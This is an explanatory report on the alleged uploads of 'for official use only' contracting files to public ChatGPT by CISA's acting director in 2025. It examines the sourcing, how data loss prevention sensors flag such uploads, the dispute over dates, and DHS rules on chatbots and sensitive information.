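# Security alerts and the DHS damage review after the acting CISA director's ChatGPT uploads

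## What happened, and how do we know?

In the summer of 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT, according to four anonymous officials who spoke to Politico. The documents held no classified information but were marked "for official use only". Automated security sensors flagged the uploads, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then reviewed whether they had harmed government security. John Sakellariadis reported the story in Politico on 27 January 2026. DHS has not published the review's conclusions.

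### People, agencies and tools

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a part of DHS that helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. Before joining CISA, Gottumukkala ran information technology for South Dakota's state government under Kristi Noem, who was then governor and had become Secretary of Homeland Security by 2025. When CISA announced him as deputy director, it said he had more than 24 years of experience in information technology and a doctorate in information systems. He also became acting director in May 2025. TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) explains that he still held the post the following January because the Senate had not confirmed Sean Plankey, President Trump's nominee for the permanent job.

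Public ChatGPT is a consumer product that anyone can open in a browser. It runs on OpenAI's systems, so a file uploaded there leaves the government's network, and OpenAI may use it to improve the service. *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (Boyce, 2024) announced the department's own chatbot, DHSChat, in December 2024 for the roughly 19,000 employees at DHS headquarters and for pilot users in ten of the department's agencies. DHSChat used the same kind of AI technology as the commercial products but ran in a secure environment so that staff could work with nonpublic data. Until then, DHS had let employees use ChatGPT and its competitors only with publicly available information.

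"For official use only" (FOUO) is a DHS marking for unclassified information that is sensitive and not meant for public release. At least some parts of the department allowed such material in DHSChat. *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* (Murray, 2025) told members of the Coast Guard, which like CISA is part of DHS, that they could use DHSChat for FOUO files and upload up to 20 documents at a time.

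### Chronology, April 2025 to January 2026

The date of the uploads is disputed. The officials' account suggests August 2025, but CISA says Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July.

- April 2025: Noem names Gottumukkala deputy director of CISA. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA’s executive director is leaving the agency* (2025) has him joining the agency that month, but according to MeriTalk's *CISA Taps Gottumukkala as Deputy Director* he was to stay in his South Dakota job until 16 May.
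- May 2025: DHS abruptly cuts off employees' access to all commercial AI tools, because it suspects some staff of using them improperly with sensitive data. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) gives this account, drawing on the news agency Reuters. Gottumukkala arrives at CISA, becomes acting director, and soon asks for permission to use ChatGPT.
- 25 June 2025: The Coast Guard tells its members to stop using commercial chatbots for work immediately, citing the new DHS policy.
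- Mid-July 2025: Gottumukkala uses ChatGPT for the last time, according to CISA.
- Late July 2025: Gottumukkala fails a counterintelligence polygraph examination, Politico later reports. DHS calls the test "unsanctioned" and puts at least six career staff on leave over it. Asked about the test in Congress the next January, he said that he did not "accept the premise of that characterization".
- August 2025: Sensors flag the uploads, according to the officials. One of them puts several alerts in the first week of the month.
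- After the alerts, on dates not made public: Senior DHS officials begin the review, and Gottumukkala meets officials at DHS and at CISA to discuss the files.
- 21 December 2025: Politico publishes its report on the polygraph.
- 18 January 2026: Politico reports that Gottumukkala tried to remove Robert Costello, CISA's chief information officer, the subject of TechRepublic's *Acting CISA Director Pushed to Remove Agency CIO*. Other political appointees had blocked the move.
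- 27 January 2026: Politico reports the ChatGPT uploads.

Gottumukkala therefore asked for ChatGPT at about the time DHS was taking it away from nearly everyone else, and for a reason directly relevant to what he allegedly did next. Neither DHS nor CISA told the public about the alerts or the review during the nearly six months between the first week of August and Politico's report.

### How many officials stand behind each claim

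Different numbers of officials vouched for different parts of Politico's account, and fewer vouched for the finer details. TechRepublic preserves most of the counts, and Cyber Security News' *CISA Chief Uploaded Sensitive Documents into Public ChatGPT* attributes the claims about the contracting files and the alerts to four officials. The right-hand column gives the public position of CISA, whose director of public affairs, Marci McCarthy, answered by email.

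| Officials | What they told Politico | CISA's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Four | Gottumukkala uploaded FOUO contracting documents to public ChatGPT, and the uploads set off automated alerts | Confirms that he used ChatGPT; silent on uploads, markings and alerts |
| Three | He personally asked for special permission soon after he arrived in May | Confirms that he had permission; silent on who asked for it |
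| Two | The review rose to the level of DHS itself, and he went over what he had uploaded with senior DHS officials | Silent |
| One | Several alerts fired in the first week of August alone | Conflicts with CISA's date for his last use, mid-July |
| One | He "forced CISA's hand" to get ChatGPT and then abused it | Calls the use "short-term and limited" |
| No count in TechRepublic's account | None of the documents was classified; he also met Costello and CISA's chief counsel, Spencer Fisher, about the incident and the handling of FOUO material | Silent |

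TechRepublic's opening paragraphs attribute the report of a DHS-level review to all four officials, but its fuller account attributes the claim that the review reached that level to only two. The lower figure is safer to rely on. Unlike the other claims, the complaint that Gottumukkala abused his access is one person's judgement of his conduct, which no log or calendar could confirm.

It is also less certain than most headlines suggest how many of the uploaded files were marked FOUO. TechRepublic describes the uploaded materials as marked FOUO without qualification. Mediaite's *Trump’s Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT*, which also works from Politico's text, says only some of the documents were marked. By either account, he uploaded at least some FOUO files. Neither outlet gives the total number of files.

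### What anonymity does to the evidence

Politico did not identify the four officials or their jobs. Readers know that the officials work for DHS, a very large department, and that Politico was satisfied they knew about the matter. Readers cannot tell whether each official read the alerts, sat in one of the meetings, or heard about both from a colleague.

The officials who described the acting director's conduct could plausibly have stayed anonymous for fear of retribution. By late January 2026, at least six career employees had been on leave over the polygraph, and he had tried to push out his own chief information officer. Speaking on the record was clearly risky, so the missing names should not count against the story. They do not support it either, because fear of retribution does not show that an official had first-hand knowledge. An unnamed source also risks little by exaggerating,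 beyond losing one reporter's trust.

The events that made people afraid also gave some of them reason to want Gottumukkala gone. When DHS moved him out of CISA in February 2026, some employees told Cybersecurity Dive that they welcomed the change, and one called him "clearly the wrong person" to lead the agency. Nothing shows that Politico's sources felt this way, and people with a grievance often tell the truth. But hostility can affect which facts a source volunteers and how they describe them, which is a good reason to trust the plain claims (files, alerts, a meeting) more than the characterisations.

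The four officials may also not be independent witnesses. If they all learned of the alerts from the same internal email, their agreement shows that the email existed but adds little evidence that it was right. The uneven counts are somewhat reassuring. If the sources were just repeating one agreed story, all four would probably have vouched for all of it. Instead, three spoke about the request for access and two about the DHS meetings, which is roughly what we would expect if each official knew a different part of the affair. This is only suggestive, because a reporter may have asked them different questions.

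A better reason to take the central claim seriously is that DHS could check it. Uploads that trigger a security alert leave records, and so do meetings with a department's lawyers. If there had been no alerts, officials with access to the records could easily have said so.

### What CISA confirmed and what it left alone

McCarthy did not deny the story and said that Gottumukkala "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place" and that his use was short-term and limited. According to the fuller statement that Mediaite printed, he last used the tool in mid-July 2025 under "an authorized temporary exception granted to some employees", and CISA continued to block ChatGPT by default for anyone without an exception.

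CISA had no interest in helping Politico's sources, but its spokeswoman, McCarthy, agreed with them that the acting director had used ChatGPT while the department blocked it for most of its staff, so this part of the account no longer depends on anonymous testimony. In his favour, McCarthy added that other employees had exceptions too. Mediaite describes ChatGPT as blocked for all DHS employees when he joined, which could easily suggest he was the only person at the agency allowed to use it. McCarthy's version is compatible with the three officials' claim that he asked for access himself, since he could have personally requested an exception that a few colleagues also had.

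In the passages that news outlets quoted, she did not say whether he had uploaded documents, whether any bore the FOUO marking, whether alerts had fired, or whether DHS had carried out a review. "Short-term and limited" describes how long and how widely he used the tool, not what he put into it. She also did not explain what the "DHS controls" were.

The lack of a denial is weak evidence on its own, because government agencies often decline to discuss internal security matters whether or not a report about them is true. It seems somewhat stronger here because McCarthy contested one detail, the month, but did not deny that there had been sensitive uploads. The uploads remain an allegation from four unnamed people.

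The other officials named in Politico's account neither confirmed nor disputed it. Costello and Joseph Mazzara, then DHS's acting general counsel, did not respond to requests for comment. Mazzara helped assess the possible harm, according to the officials who spoke to Politico. Politico could not reach Fisher or Antoine McCord, DHS's chief information officer.

### Why the other coverage does not add witnesses

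The upload story is less well attested than the dozens of headlines suggest. TechRepublic, Mediaite and Cyber Security News all credit Politico and add no sources of their own. Even outlets that know the agency well relied on Politico for the uploads. In February 2026 Cybersecurity Dive had several CISA employees as sources and its own scoop about Costello's removal, yet it attributed the upload story to Politico. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA acting director moved to new DHS role* (2026) did the same, although its reporter had a DHS official as a source on the reassignment. The only new reporting came from Hansen, a reporter at the government-technology publication MeriTalk, who obtained McCarthy's statement by email. That strengthens the record of what CISA said but does not corroborate the officials' claims.

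Congress had no further evidence, at least in public. Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February and cited Politico's article for both the uploads and the conversation with senior DHS officials. He first asked whether the allegations were accurate.

Retelling can also obscure where a detail comes from. Freestone (2026), in *CISA's ChatGPT Incident Exposes a Bigger AI Governance Problem*, writes of "at least four" documents and links to Grassley's letter, but the letter gives no number because Grassley was asking for a list of the files. The count more likely comes from Politico's report, so the letter does not corroborate it. Freestone also places the uploads between mid-July and early August 2025. That range starts at CISA's date for the last use of ChatGPT and ends at the officials' date for the alerts. Neither CISA's statement nor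 the officials' claims, as other outlets relay them, describe uploads spread over those weeks, and a reader could not tell from the range that the two sides disagree.

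## What did the automated alerts detect, and when?

The four officials who spoke to Politico said "cybersecurity sensors at CISA" flagged the uploads. The American Bazaar's *Indian American acting cyber chief accused of leaking sensitive files* (2026), which follows Politico's text closely, says such warnings are meant to stop the theft or accidental disclosure of government material from federal networks.

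No press account identifies the product that raised the alerts or the rule that the files matched. CISA has not disclosed those details or the number of files, and it has not said whether the software blocked any of the uploads.

### What kind of sensor?

Several kinds of monitoring in a federal network could be called a "sensor". CISA runs one of them for many agencies. DHS's *NCPS* (2019), a privacy assessment of that system, describes software that passively observes traffic to and from agencies' networks and alerts analysts when it detects a cyber threat they have defined in advance. That system is a poor match for this case, because a manager sending contract files to a popular website does not look like an attack by a hacker or a virus.

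DHS also watches for employees who might misuse their access. According to Route Fifty's *DHS expands insider threat program* (2020), a "person-centric tool" alerts the department to a possible insider threat, which its Insider Threat Operations Center can investigate. The tool draws on data including security records, personnel files and contract information.

The alerts most likely came from data loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects outgoing files and text for sensitive content and can log or block a transfer or issue a warning. CISA's *TIC 3.0 Security Capabilities Catalog* (2023), a list of protections for agencies' internet connections, defines DLP as technology that detects the movement of agency data out of a network, "either malicious or accidental". This closely resembles Politico's account, which said the warnings were meant to guard against theft or accidental disclosure.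 The link to DLP is an inference, and one upload could have set off more than one kind of system.

### How DLP handles a file sent to a chatbot

The general method is well documented, but CISA has not published its own set-up, which may differ from what follows.

Federal agencies choose many of their protections from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection*, a page from the federal programme for cloud security, reproduces the basic control for network boundaries: an organisation should monitor and control communications at its connections to the outside. A more specific NIST control, *Prevent Exfiltration*, covers intentional and unintentional losses alike and allows for checks both on individual computers and at the edge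 of the network. An upload to a web chatbot can therefore pass more than one inspection point:

1. The user selects a file in the browser. Software on the computer, known as an endpoint agent, can inspect the file before it leaves.
2. The browser encrypts the file and sends it towards the website. On many office networks it first reaches a proxy, a server that relays web traffic. If users must log in to the proxy, it can tell whose file it is.
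3. The proxy decrypts the traffic, inspects it, encrypts it again and passes it on. CISA calls this "break and inspect". Without decryption, the proxy could see roughly where the data was going and how much of it there was, but could not read the document.
4. The DLP software compares the content with its rules.
5. If a rule matches, the software does what an administrator has told it to do in that case: keep a log entry, warn the user, block the upload, or some combination.
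6. The alert goes to a security analyst, who decides whether it matters.

Some products do the first inspection inside the browser. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which maps security products to attackers' techniques, gives the example of Google's BeyondCorp Enterprise. BeyondCorp Enterprise can check files that users upload through Chrome and text that they paste or drag into a page, and administrators can set it to block uploads.

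One way the software can compare a file with the rules is to look for a label, a machine-readable tag attached to the file. CISA's *Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation Program Technical Capabilities Volume Two* (2023) sets requirements for the security tools that a CISA programme supplies to federal agencies. It requires one set of tools to find and label sensitive data, and the DLP tools then rely on those labels. The labels follow the categories of controlled unclassified information (CUI), the government-wide system created to replace agency markings such as FOUO. An agency's older policies stay in force until it has adopted CUI.

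Software can also search the text itself. CyberDefenders' *What is Data Loss Prevention (DLP)?* lists searches for keywords and patterns, such as an organisation's internal terms or the format of a credit card number. It also lists fingerprinting, in which the software computes a compact signature from a known sensitive file so that it can detect the same material elsewhere.

All these methods produce false alarms. Many ordinary government forms have a box headed "for official use only" for a clerk's reference number, and a training manual explaining the marking would repeat the phrase many times. Labels can also be wrong, which is why CISA requires the tools to recategorise incorrectly labelled data. An alert shows only that something matched a rule, so someone still has to open the file to find out whether it was sensitive.

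Some alerts do not depend on the content of what is sent. NIST's exfiltration control mentions analysing traffic for unusual volumes, and CISA gives "anomalous user behavior" as a possible trigger. The sensors in this case may have matched the marking "for official use only", or they may have reacted only to the destination or the amount of data. If so, officials may not have noticed the markings until they went through the files with Gottumukkala. The alerts therefore support the claim that he sent something to ChatGPT more strongly than the claim about how the documents were marked.

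### Did the software block anything?

Security software can issue an alert whether it blocks an upload or allows it, so reports of alerts do not establish whether the files reached OpenAI. The officials' account of the DHS review suggests that at least one did, because DHS would have had little to assess if the software had blocked every file.

CISA requires DLP tools to prevent unauthorised transfers of sensitive data, not just report them, but each agency's policy defines what is unauthorised. The software may have let the uploads through because an administrator had set the relevant rule to send an alert without blocking, which is common when a rule produces many false alarms. It may also have treated an approved user's uploads as authorised, or blocked some files and missed others.

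It is also unclear whether Gottumukkala knew about the alerts at the time, because some rules show the user a warning and others only log the event. FedScoop's *DHS employees might not know what personal information CDM collects* covers a privacy assessment of another DHS monitoring service. The assessment found that the department could not explicitly notify staff when the service collected their information or what it collected. Several alerts in a week could mean that he kept going after a warning, or could equally mean that he saw nothing unusual until somebody called him to a meeting.

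### Why an approved user can still set off alerts

Gottumukkala had an exception that let him open ChatGPT, but his use of it still triggered security sensors. The exception applied to access rules, which govern the websites a person can reach. Separate content rules govern what may leave the network, whichever website it is going to.

Two tools in CISA's catalogue show how this can work. Domain category filtering lets an agency set rules for whole classes of website, such as blocking all AI chatbots. An authenticated proxy identifies the user making each request and can apply different rules to different people. To grant an exception, an administrator can add one person to a group that may open ChatGPT. The proxy then lets that person's browser connect, but the DLP software still inspects what the browser sends.

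The alerts are therefore compatible with CISA spokeswoman McCarthy's statement that the acting director had permission "with DHS controls in place". Content inspection may have been one of those controls, in which case the controls detected the uploads but probably did not prevent all of them.

An administrator could also write an exception so broad that it turned off inspection for the approved user. The alerts suggest that nobody did this for Gottumukkala, or at least that one sensor kept monitoring him.

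### Why the number of alerts does not give the number of files

News reports of "multiple" warnings can easily give the impression of many leaked documents. A made-up example shows why the two numbers can differ. Suppose that someone uploads three files to a chatbot. Each file matches two rules, one for the phrase "for official use only" and one for the format of a contract number. Two sensors, an endpoint agent and a proxy, each apply both rules, and each sensor creates a separate alert for every match. The total is:

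3 files × 2 rules × 2 sensors = 12 alerts

An analyst who saw only the total could not tell which three files produced it, because other combinations would give the same total. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Different files | Times each file was sent | Rules matched | Sensors | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

A user could realistically send one file three times. If the software blocks an upload, the user may assume the website is faulty and try again. Each attempt creates more alerts even though nothing has left the network, so a high count could mean that the blocking worked.

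The count can also be too low. Many security teams use software that groups related alerts into one incident so that analysts do not have to review repeated alerts. A person who sent 40 files in one sitting might then appear in the queue only once.

A single file could therefore have set off the "several alerts in the first week of August." The officials' use of the plural "documents" is better evidence of multiple files, because that word refers to the files themselves.

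### Were the uploads in July or August?

CISA and the officials appear to disagree about the timing. If CISA's "mid-July" means about July 15, the alerts in the first week of August came 17 to 23 days after the last use the agency acknowledges.

However, CISA gave a date for the last use of ChatGPT, while the officials gave one for the alerts. In the accounts by The American Bazaar and TechRepublic, no official says what day Gottumukkala uploaded a file. The American Bazaar dates his meetings with CISA's chief information officer and chief counsel to August. If that is right, senior staff knew about the uploads by the end of that month.

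Both dates could be correct if he uploaded the files by mid-July and the alerts came late. A sensor might have created an alert in July that no analyst opened until August, and an official could easily remember August as when "the sensors flagged it". Staff might also have searched for old uploads. CISA requires its data-discovery tools to search for sensitive material on a schedule, after particular events and whenever an authorised user asks. A search in August could have found marked files on his computer, and analysts could then have matched them to web traffic records from July. DHS had cut off commercial AI tools in May because it suspected misuse, so it had a reason to check how people with exceptions had used them.

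This explanation has some problems. DLP alerts normally fire at the time of the upload, because they are meant to stop documents from leaving and are of little use two weeks later. It would also be hard to run new content rules over old traffic, because few organisations store full copies of everything their staff send. An earlier version of the federal rules on internet connections required agencies to keep only 24 hours of captured traffic, and CISA's 2023 catalogue dropped that requirement.

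The phrase "in the first week of August alone" suggests that there were other alerts at other times, which sounds more like continuing use than one search through old records. Hansen, who pointed out the conflict between the dates in MeriTalk, understood it differently and wrote that the warnings were "as recent as" that week. The phrase passed from an official to a reporter and then to other outlets, so its exact wording is weak evidence.

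The simplest explanation for the August alerts is that Gottumukkala was still using ChatGPT then. CISA's statement would then be wrong, or true only if read very literally. On that reading, McCarthy's phrase "under an authorized temporary exception" covers only his authorised use and does not rule out later use without permission. Most people would not read it that way, and nothing shows that she intended it.

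If he used ChatGPT after his exception expired, it is also unclear how he got in, since CISA blocked it for anyone without an exception. An administrator may not have restored the block right away. He might also have set off alerts by trying to use ChatGPT after the block was restored, but that does not fit the officials' claim that he uploaded documents.

CISA had an interest in the earlier date because it keeps all of his use within the period of the exception. But naming any date was a risk, since officials who had already spoken to Politico might have had access to the logs, and a false date would have given them an obvious reason to speak again.

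Finally, someone may have made a mistake. The officials spoke to Politico more than five months after the events and may have mistaken the date of the August meetings for that of the alerts, especially if they all got the date from the same source. McCarthy may have relied on Gottumukkala's memory or the planned end of his exception instead of the logs. The monitoring data could also contain errors, and the privacy assessment that FedScoop described identified a risk that such errors would go uncorrected. A wrong computer clock is an unlikely cause, though, since clocks on office networks tend to drift by seconds or minutes, not weeks.

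The public evidence does not clearly favour any of these explanations. Late detection would not require anyone to have given a false date, but use in August fits better with how DLP normally works. If he uploaded the files in July, they were outside the government's network for at least two weeks before anyone is known to have acted, which reflects badly on CISA's monitoring. If he uploaded them in August, the monitoring was prompt, but he was using ChatGPT after the date CISA says he stopped, and perhaps without permission.

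### Which logs would decide

Together, CISA, DHS and OpenAI should have had the records to resolve this. The table lists records that agencies and companies commonly keep, though CISA may not have had all of them.

| Record | What it would contain | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy log | His connections to ChatGPT, with times and the amount of data sent | Whether he used it on CISA's network after mid-July |
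| Endpoint log | Names of files sent through the browser, with times | When he uploaded each file, and how many there were |
| DLP alert records | The rule that matched, the software's response, and the times of both upload and alert | Whether the alerts came late, and whether the software blocked anything |
| History of changes to DLP rules | Dates of new rules and of searches through old data | Whether staff went looking for earlier uploads in August |
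| Analysts' case notes | When someone first opened each alert and whom they told | Whether "August" refers to the detection or to the response |
| Exception record | Start and end dates, and the day the block returned | Whether any use in August had permission |
| ChatGPT account history | Upload times recorded by OpenAI | Whether the government's own records are right |

The DLP alert records would probably be enough on their own to settle the dates, if they list upload and alert times separately. If both times fall in August, CISA's date is wrong. If the uploads are from July and the alerts from August, both sides were right.

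The exception record should exist whatever tools CISA used. Aerospace Corporation's *SC-7(4)* reproduces a NIST control under which an organisation documents each exception to its network traffic rules, including its reason and duration, then reviews the exceptions and removes those it no longer needs. NIST's control on exfiltration also calls for tests, which would show how quickly CISA's sensors normally raised an alert.

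It is harder to know whether the other logs were complete. The logging rules in force in the summer of 2025 came from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Young (2021), in *Improving the Federal Government’s Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents*, told agencies that logs were "invaluable" for detecting and investigating incidents. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that only three of 23 agencies met all the logging requirements in August 2023, while 17 were in the lowest category, "not effective". Those figures are two years older than the uploads and do not show how good CISA's own logs were in 2025.

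OMB replaced the rules in May 2026, partly because of the cost of storing so much data. According to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026), agencies must now keep logs searchable for at least six months, with synchronised timestamps, and make them readily available to the agency's main security operations centre. That minimum does not protect routine logs from the summer of 2025. The older rules still applied in February 2026, when Senator Grassley asked Gottumukkala for all records of the "actual scope" of his ChatGPT use. Whether the 2025 logs still exist may depend on whether the DHS reviewers kept copies.

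## What rules covered the access and the documents?

To do what the four officials describe, Gottumukkala needed permission both to access ChatGPT and to upload those particular documents. CISA has confirmed that he had permission to access ChatGPT. Separate and much older rules covered the documents.

### DHS policy on chatbots, 2023 to 2026

DHS began to let its staff use commercial chatbots in autumn 2023. On 24 October, Eric Hysen, then its chief information officer, signed a memo that provided for a list of conditionally approved tools. These included ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases commercial generative AI guidance*, staff could use them "on open-source information only", meaning information already available to the public. Hysen suggested using them to write first drafts, summarise public research and prepare for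 meetings.

Employees still had to ask permission before using commercial AI tools, FedScoop reported at the time. The policy applied only to public products, not to AI that DHS might build into its own systems. DHS (2023) published a privacy assessment of the commercial tools that November. By the end of 2024, thousands of employees had taken training and were using the tools, according to Boyce.

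From December 2024, some staff also had DHSChat for internal material. They could use it alongside the commercial tools for about five months, until DHS cut those tools off in May 2025.

The May date comes from Reuters, as relayed by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, not from a DHS document. The nearest official confirmation is Murray's Coast Guard notice, which cited a new DHS policy on 25 June. DHS may have cut off access first and written the policy afterwards, or the Coast Guard may have taken a few weeks to pass it on.

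DHS was still rolling out DHSChat that summer. Murray wrote in late June that it had "just" opened to everyone in the Coast Guard, six months after headquarters staff got it. Some CISA employees may therefore have had no approved chatbot for internal documents when Gottumukkala asked for ChatGPT, but it would be surprising if the agency's acting director could not have got a DHSChat account.

Less is public about which AI tools DHS staff may use in 2026. CISA said in January that it still blocked ChatGPT by default. The Coast Guard's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools* lists DHSChat, the Army's CamoGPT and the Air Force's NIPRGPT, but the Coast Guard is a military service, so CISA's civilian staff may not have access to the two military tools. DHSChat is their most likely option because it belongs to DHS.

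The government-wide rules have also changed since the uploads. On 30 March 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees how agencies protect sensitive information, issued its first notice of the year, on using classified information and CUI with AI. ISOO (2026) acknowledged that agencies were often adopting AI faster than anyone could write guidance. The notice covers how agencies handle data, not which products DHS employees may use.

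### Who granted the exception, and on what terms?

Gottumukkala took his request to CISA's Office of the Chief Information Officer, according to Mediaite, which was following Politico's reporting. He outranked everyone in that office, so the staff may have found it hard to refuse him. One official's complaint that he "forced CISA's hand" suggests that at least some of them were reluctant. His rank does not make the exception improper, because any agency head would have to ask someone more junior.

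In her statement to Hansen and other reporters, McCarthy did not name the person who approved the exception. This could matter because DHS, not CISA, imposed the ban. If the DHS policy let each agency make its own exceptions, approval by CISA's chief information officer would have been enough. Otherwise, someone at DHS would have had to agree. The Coast Guard's summary of the policy does not mention exceptions, although McCarthy said that "some employees" had them.

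The department's earlier policy gives some idea of what the unspecified "DHS controls" might have been. According to MeriTalk's coverage of the 2023 privacy assessment, users had to complete training and follow rules of behaviour. DHS could have attached the same conditions to the 2025 exceptions or written new ones. The table lists some possibilities.

| Possible control | Why it is plausible | What it would mean for FOUO uploads |
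|---|---|---|
| Training and rules of behaviour | DHS required them in 2023 | He should have known the limits, but nothing would physically stop him |
| Public information only | Hysen's memo set this limit in 2023 | Uploading FOUO files would break the terms of the exception |
| An end date | CISA called the exception "temporary" | No effect until that date |
| Inspection of outgoing files | Many organisations do this, and sensors did flag the uploads | Software could detect the files and perhaps block them |
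| An account setting that keeps chats out of OpenAI's training data | ChatGPT offers one | One later risk would be smaller, but the upload would be no more permissible |

These controls vary widely in strength, so "with DHS controls in place" could describe either a closely supervised trial or an ordinary ChatGPT account whose owner had taken a training course.

### What "for official use only" means

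DHS set its rules for FOUO material in May 2004. Its *Safeguarding Sensitive But Unclassified (For Official Use Only) Information* (2004) defines FOUO as "unclassified information of a sensitive nature, not otherwise categorized by statute or regulation", whose unauthorised disclosure could harm a person's privacy or welfare, a federal programme, or other operations essential to the national interest.

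The department soon revised the directive and renumbered it 11042.1. In a letter, *DHS Closes the Door on Accessing FOIA-able Information* (2005), the watchdog group POGO dated the revision to 6 January 2005 and objected to the breadth of the rules. A DHS web page for the revised version, *Management Directive 11042.1 Safeguarding Sensitive But Unclassified (For Official Use Only) Information* (2015), repeats the original's statement of purpose word for word, but the revision may have changed individual provisions of the 2004 text.

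The 2004 directive lists 11 types of information that staff should treat as FOUO, from personal data covered by the Privacy Act to reports on weaknesses in a building's security. Any employee or contractor can mark information of a listed type, and a supervisor can also mark other information. The marking therefore shows that somebody at DHS considered the document sensitive. No one else is required to check that judgement, and the author of a template could have made it many years earlier.

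FOUO documents receive modest protection. People do not need a security clearance to read them. Staff may keep them in a locked desk drawer, send them by first-class post, fax them over an ordinary line, or use regular email where encryption is impractical.

But they must not give it to anyone who lacks a "need-to-know", meaning a need for the information to do authorised government work. They must not post it on a public website or send it to a personal email account. Any computer system that stores FOUO material must be certified and accredited under federal and DHS standards.

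The directive also bars officials from using the marking to hide negligence or embarrassment. The marking does not automatically exempt a document from release under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets the public request government records. A member of the public could in principle request one of the uploaded files and receive it after a case-by-case review.

### How FOUO relates to CUI

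By 2025 CUI should have been replacing FOUO. A November 2010 executive order created the CUI programme because each agency had invented its own markings. ISOO's *Annual Report to the President of the United States* for the 2024 financial year explains that the old system led agencies to protect similar documents differently and to restrict sharing more than necessary.

DHS told ISOO that it had completed its CUI policy by the end of that financial year, in September 2024, but it listed the completion date for its information systems as "TBD" (to be determined). ISOO's original deadline for the systems work was December 2021. Only 41% of agencies had finished it, but every other cabinet department had either done so or given a target date.

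Parts of DHS kept using the old FOUO marking after the department adopted its new policy. In June 2025 the Coast Guard's chatbot guidance still listed FOUO and CUI as separate kinds of material. Barido's *Coast Guard Adopts Controlled Unclassified Information Framework to Better Protect Sensitive Information* announced the service's change to CUI markings "effective immediately" and called FOUO a legacy label. The FOUO markings on CISA's contracting files in the summer of 2025 are therefore not suspicious. The files may have been old, or staff may have kept using a familiar label.

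A FOUO document is not automatically CUI. Information is CUI only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for its protection, whereas DHS defined FOUO as sensitive information that no statute or regulation had already categorised. In practice, staff used the FOUO label for both legally protected information and other sensitive material. A contracting file marked FOUO might contain a bidder's prices, which would be CUI because federal law protects them, or an internal project timetable that DHS preferred to keep private but no law covered. Somebody would have to read the files to know whether the CUI rules applied to them.

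### Why contracting files can be sensitive

A contracting file is most sensitive before the government has chosen a supplier. At that stage it may contain the competing bids, the agency's own cost estimate, and the evaluators' scores and comments, known as source selection information. For example, if a rival planning to bid $9 million learned that the leading bid was $9.8 million, it could offer $9.7 million instead, and the government would pay $700,000 more than it needed to. Federal law forbids officials to disclose bids or source selection information before the contract is awarded, regardless of how the documents are marked.

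Some of the information stays sensitive after the award. A supplier's detailed prices and technical methods are useful to its competitors, and "information that could be sold for profit" is one of the directive's 11 types. The list also includes security plans, threat assessments, and information about DHS's internal computer systems, such as the names and versions of applications and the connections between networks.

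A contract for security software can easily include such details, since the supplier must know what it is protecting. An attacker who knows which version of a product an agency runs can look up that version's known flaws. The concern is greater at CISA than at most agencies because it also supplies security tools to other parts of the government.

Plenty of contracting paperwork is much less sensitive. Agencies publish many of their requests for bids, so a draft of one may be sensitive for only a few weeks. The published accounts leave unclear which contracts and suppliers were involved in this case, and whether CISA was still choosing between bidders.

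### Did permission to use ChatGPT cover the documents?

Federal agencies usually treat permission to use a chatbot as separate from permission to give it a particular document. In 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made ChatGPT available to all its divisions, so its staff did not need an exception like Gottumukkala's. HHS (2025) still prohibited them from entering procurement-sensitive information, CUI or internal deliberations.

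The Department of the Interior (2026) allows public AI tools only for work that involves no sensitive data, such as procurement-sensitive material or controlled unclassified information (CUI). It treats any sharing or processing of data outside its approved limits, which it calls the "trust boundary," as a leak. By that standard, uploading a sensitive file to public ChatGPT is a leak even if no one at OpenAI opens it.

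Neither department's rules applied to CISA, but DHS had set the same kind of limit in 2023, when it approved ChatGPT for public information only. It built DHSChat so that staff could use a chatbot with non-public information. DHS then withdrew ChatGPT because it suspected that employees were misusing sensitive data. It would be odd for DHS to respond by granting a few people exceptions to upload more sensitive data than before.

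Parts of the 2004 directive could support Gottumukkala's uploads. It lets the person who holds a document decide who needs to know its contents, and it has no rule about chatbots because it was written long before ChatGPT. It also allows unencrypted email, which passes through private companies' servers just as ChatGPT uploads do. Gottumukkala might have argued that ChatGPT was helping him do government work and was no riskier than the mail.

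The directive allows a manager responsible for the information, or for the person who created it, to remove the FOUO designation. As acting director, he could probably have removed it from documents that originated at CISA.

These arguments are fairly weak. The email provision covers sending a document to someone entitled to read it, and OpenAI was not an intended reader of CISA's contracting files. The directive's closest match is its ban on sending FOUO material to personal email accounts, where a private company also stores a copy outside the government's control. The requirement to accredit any system that stores FOUO is an even bigger obstacle for a consumer website. McCarthy has not suggested that the acting director removed the marking, and removing it would not have lifted the legal protection for bids.

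The uploads therefore probably broke DHS's rules, if the officials have described them correctly. That conclusion could change if the written terms of the exception expressly allowed FOUO material. The terms would also show whether Gottumukkala had clear instructions. An official who ignores an explicit limit is more culpable than one who assumes too much from an exception with no stated conditions, though the acting head of a cyber defence agency could be expected to know better in either case.

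### What DHS must do after an exposure

Under the 2004 directive, an employee or contractor who learns that FOUO information has been lost, compromised or improperly disclosed must report it immediately, and no later than the next working day. The report goes to the person or office that created the document and to the local security official. If the incident involves a DHS computer system, it must also be reported to the agency's incident response centre. Senior managers must be told without delay if the disclosure could physically endanger someone or compromise an operation.

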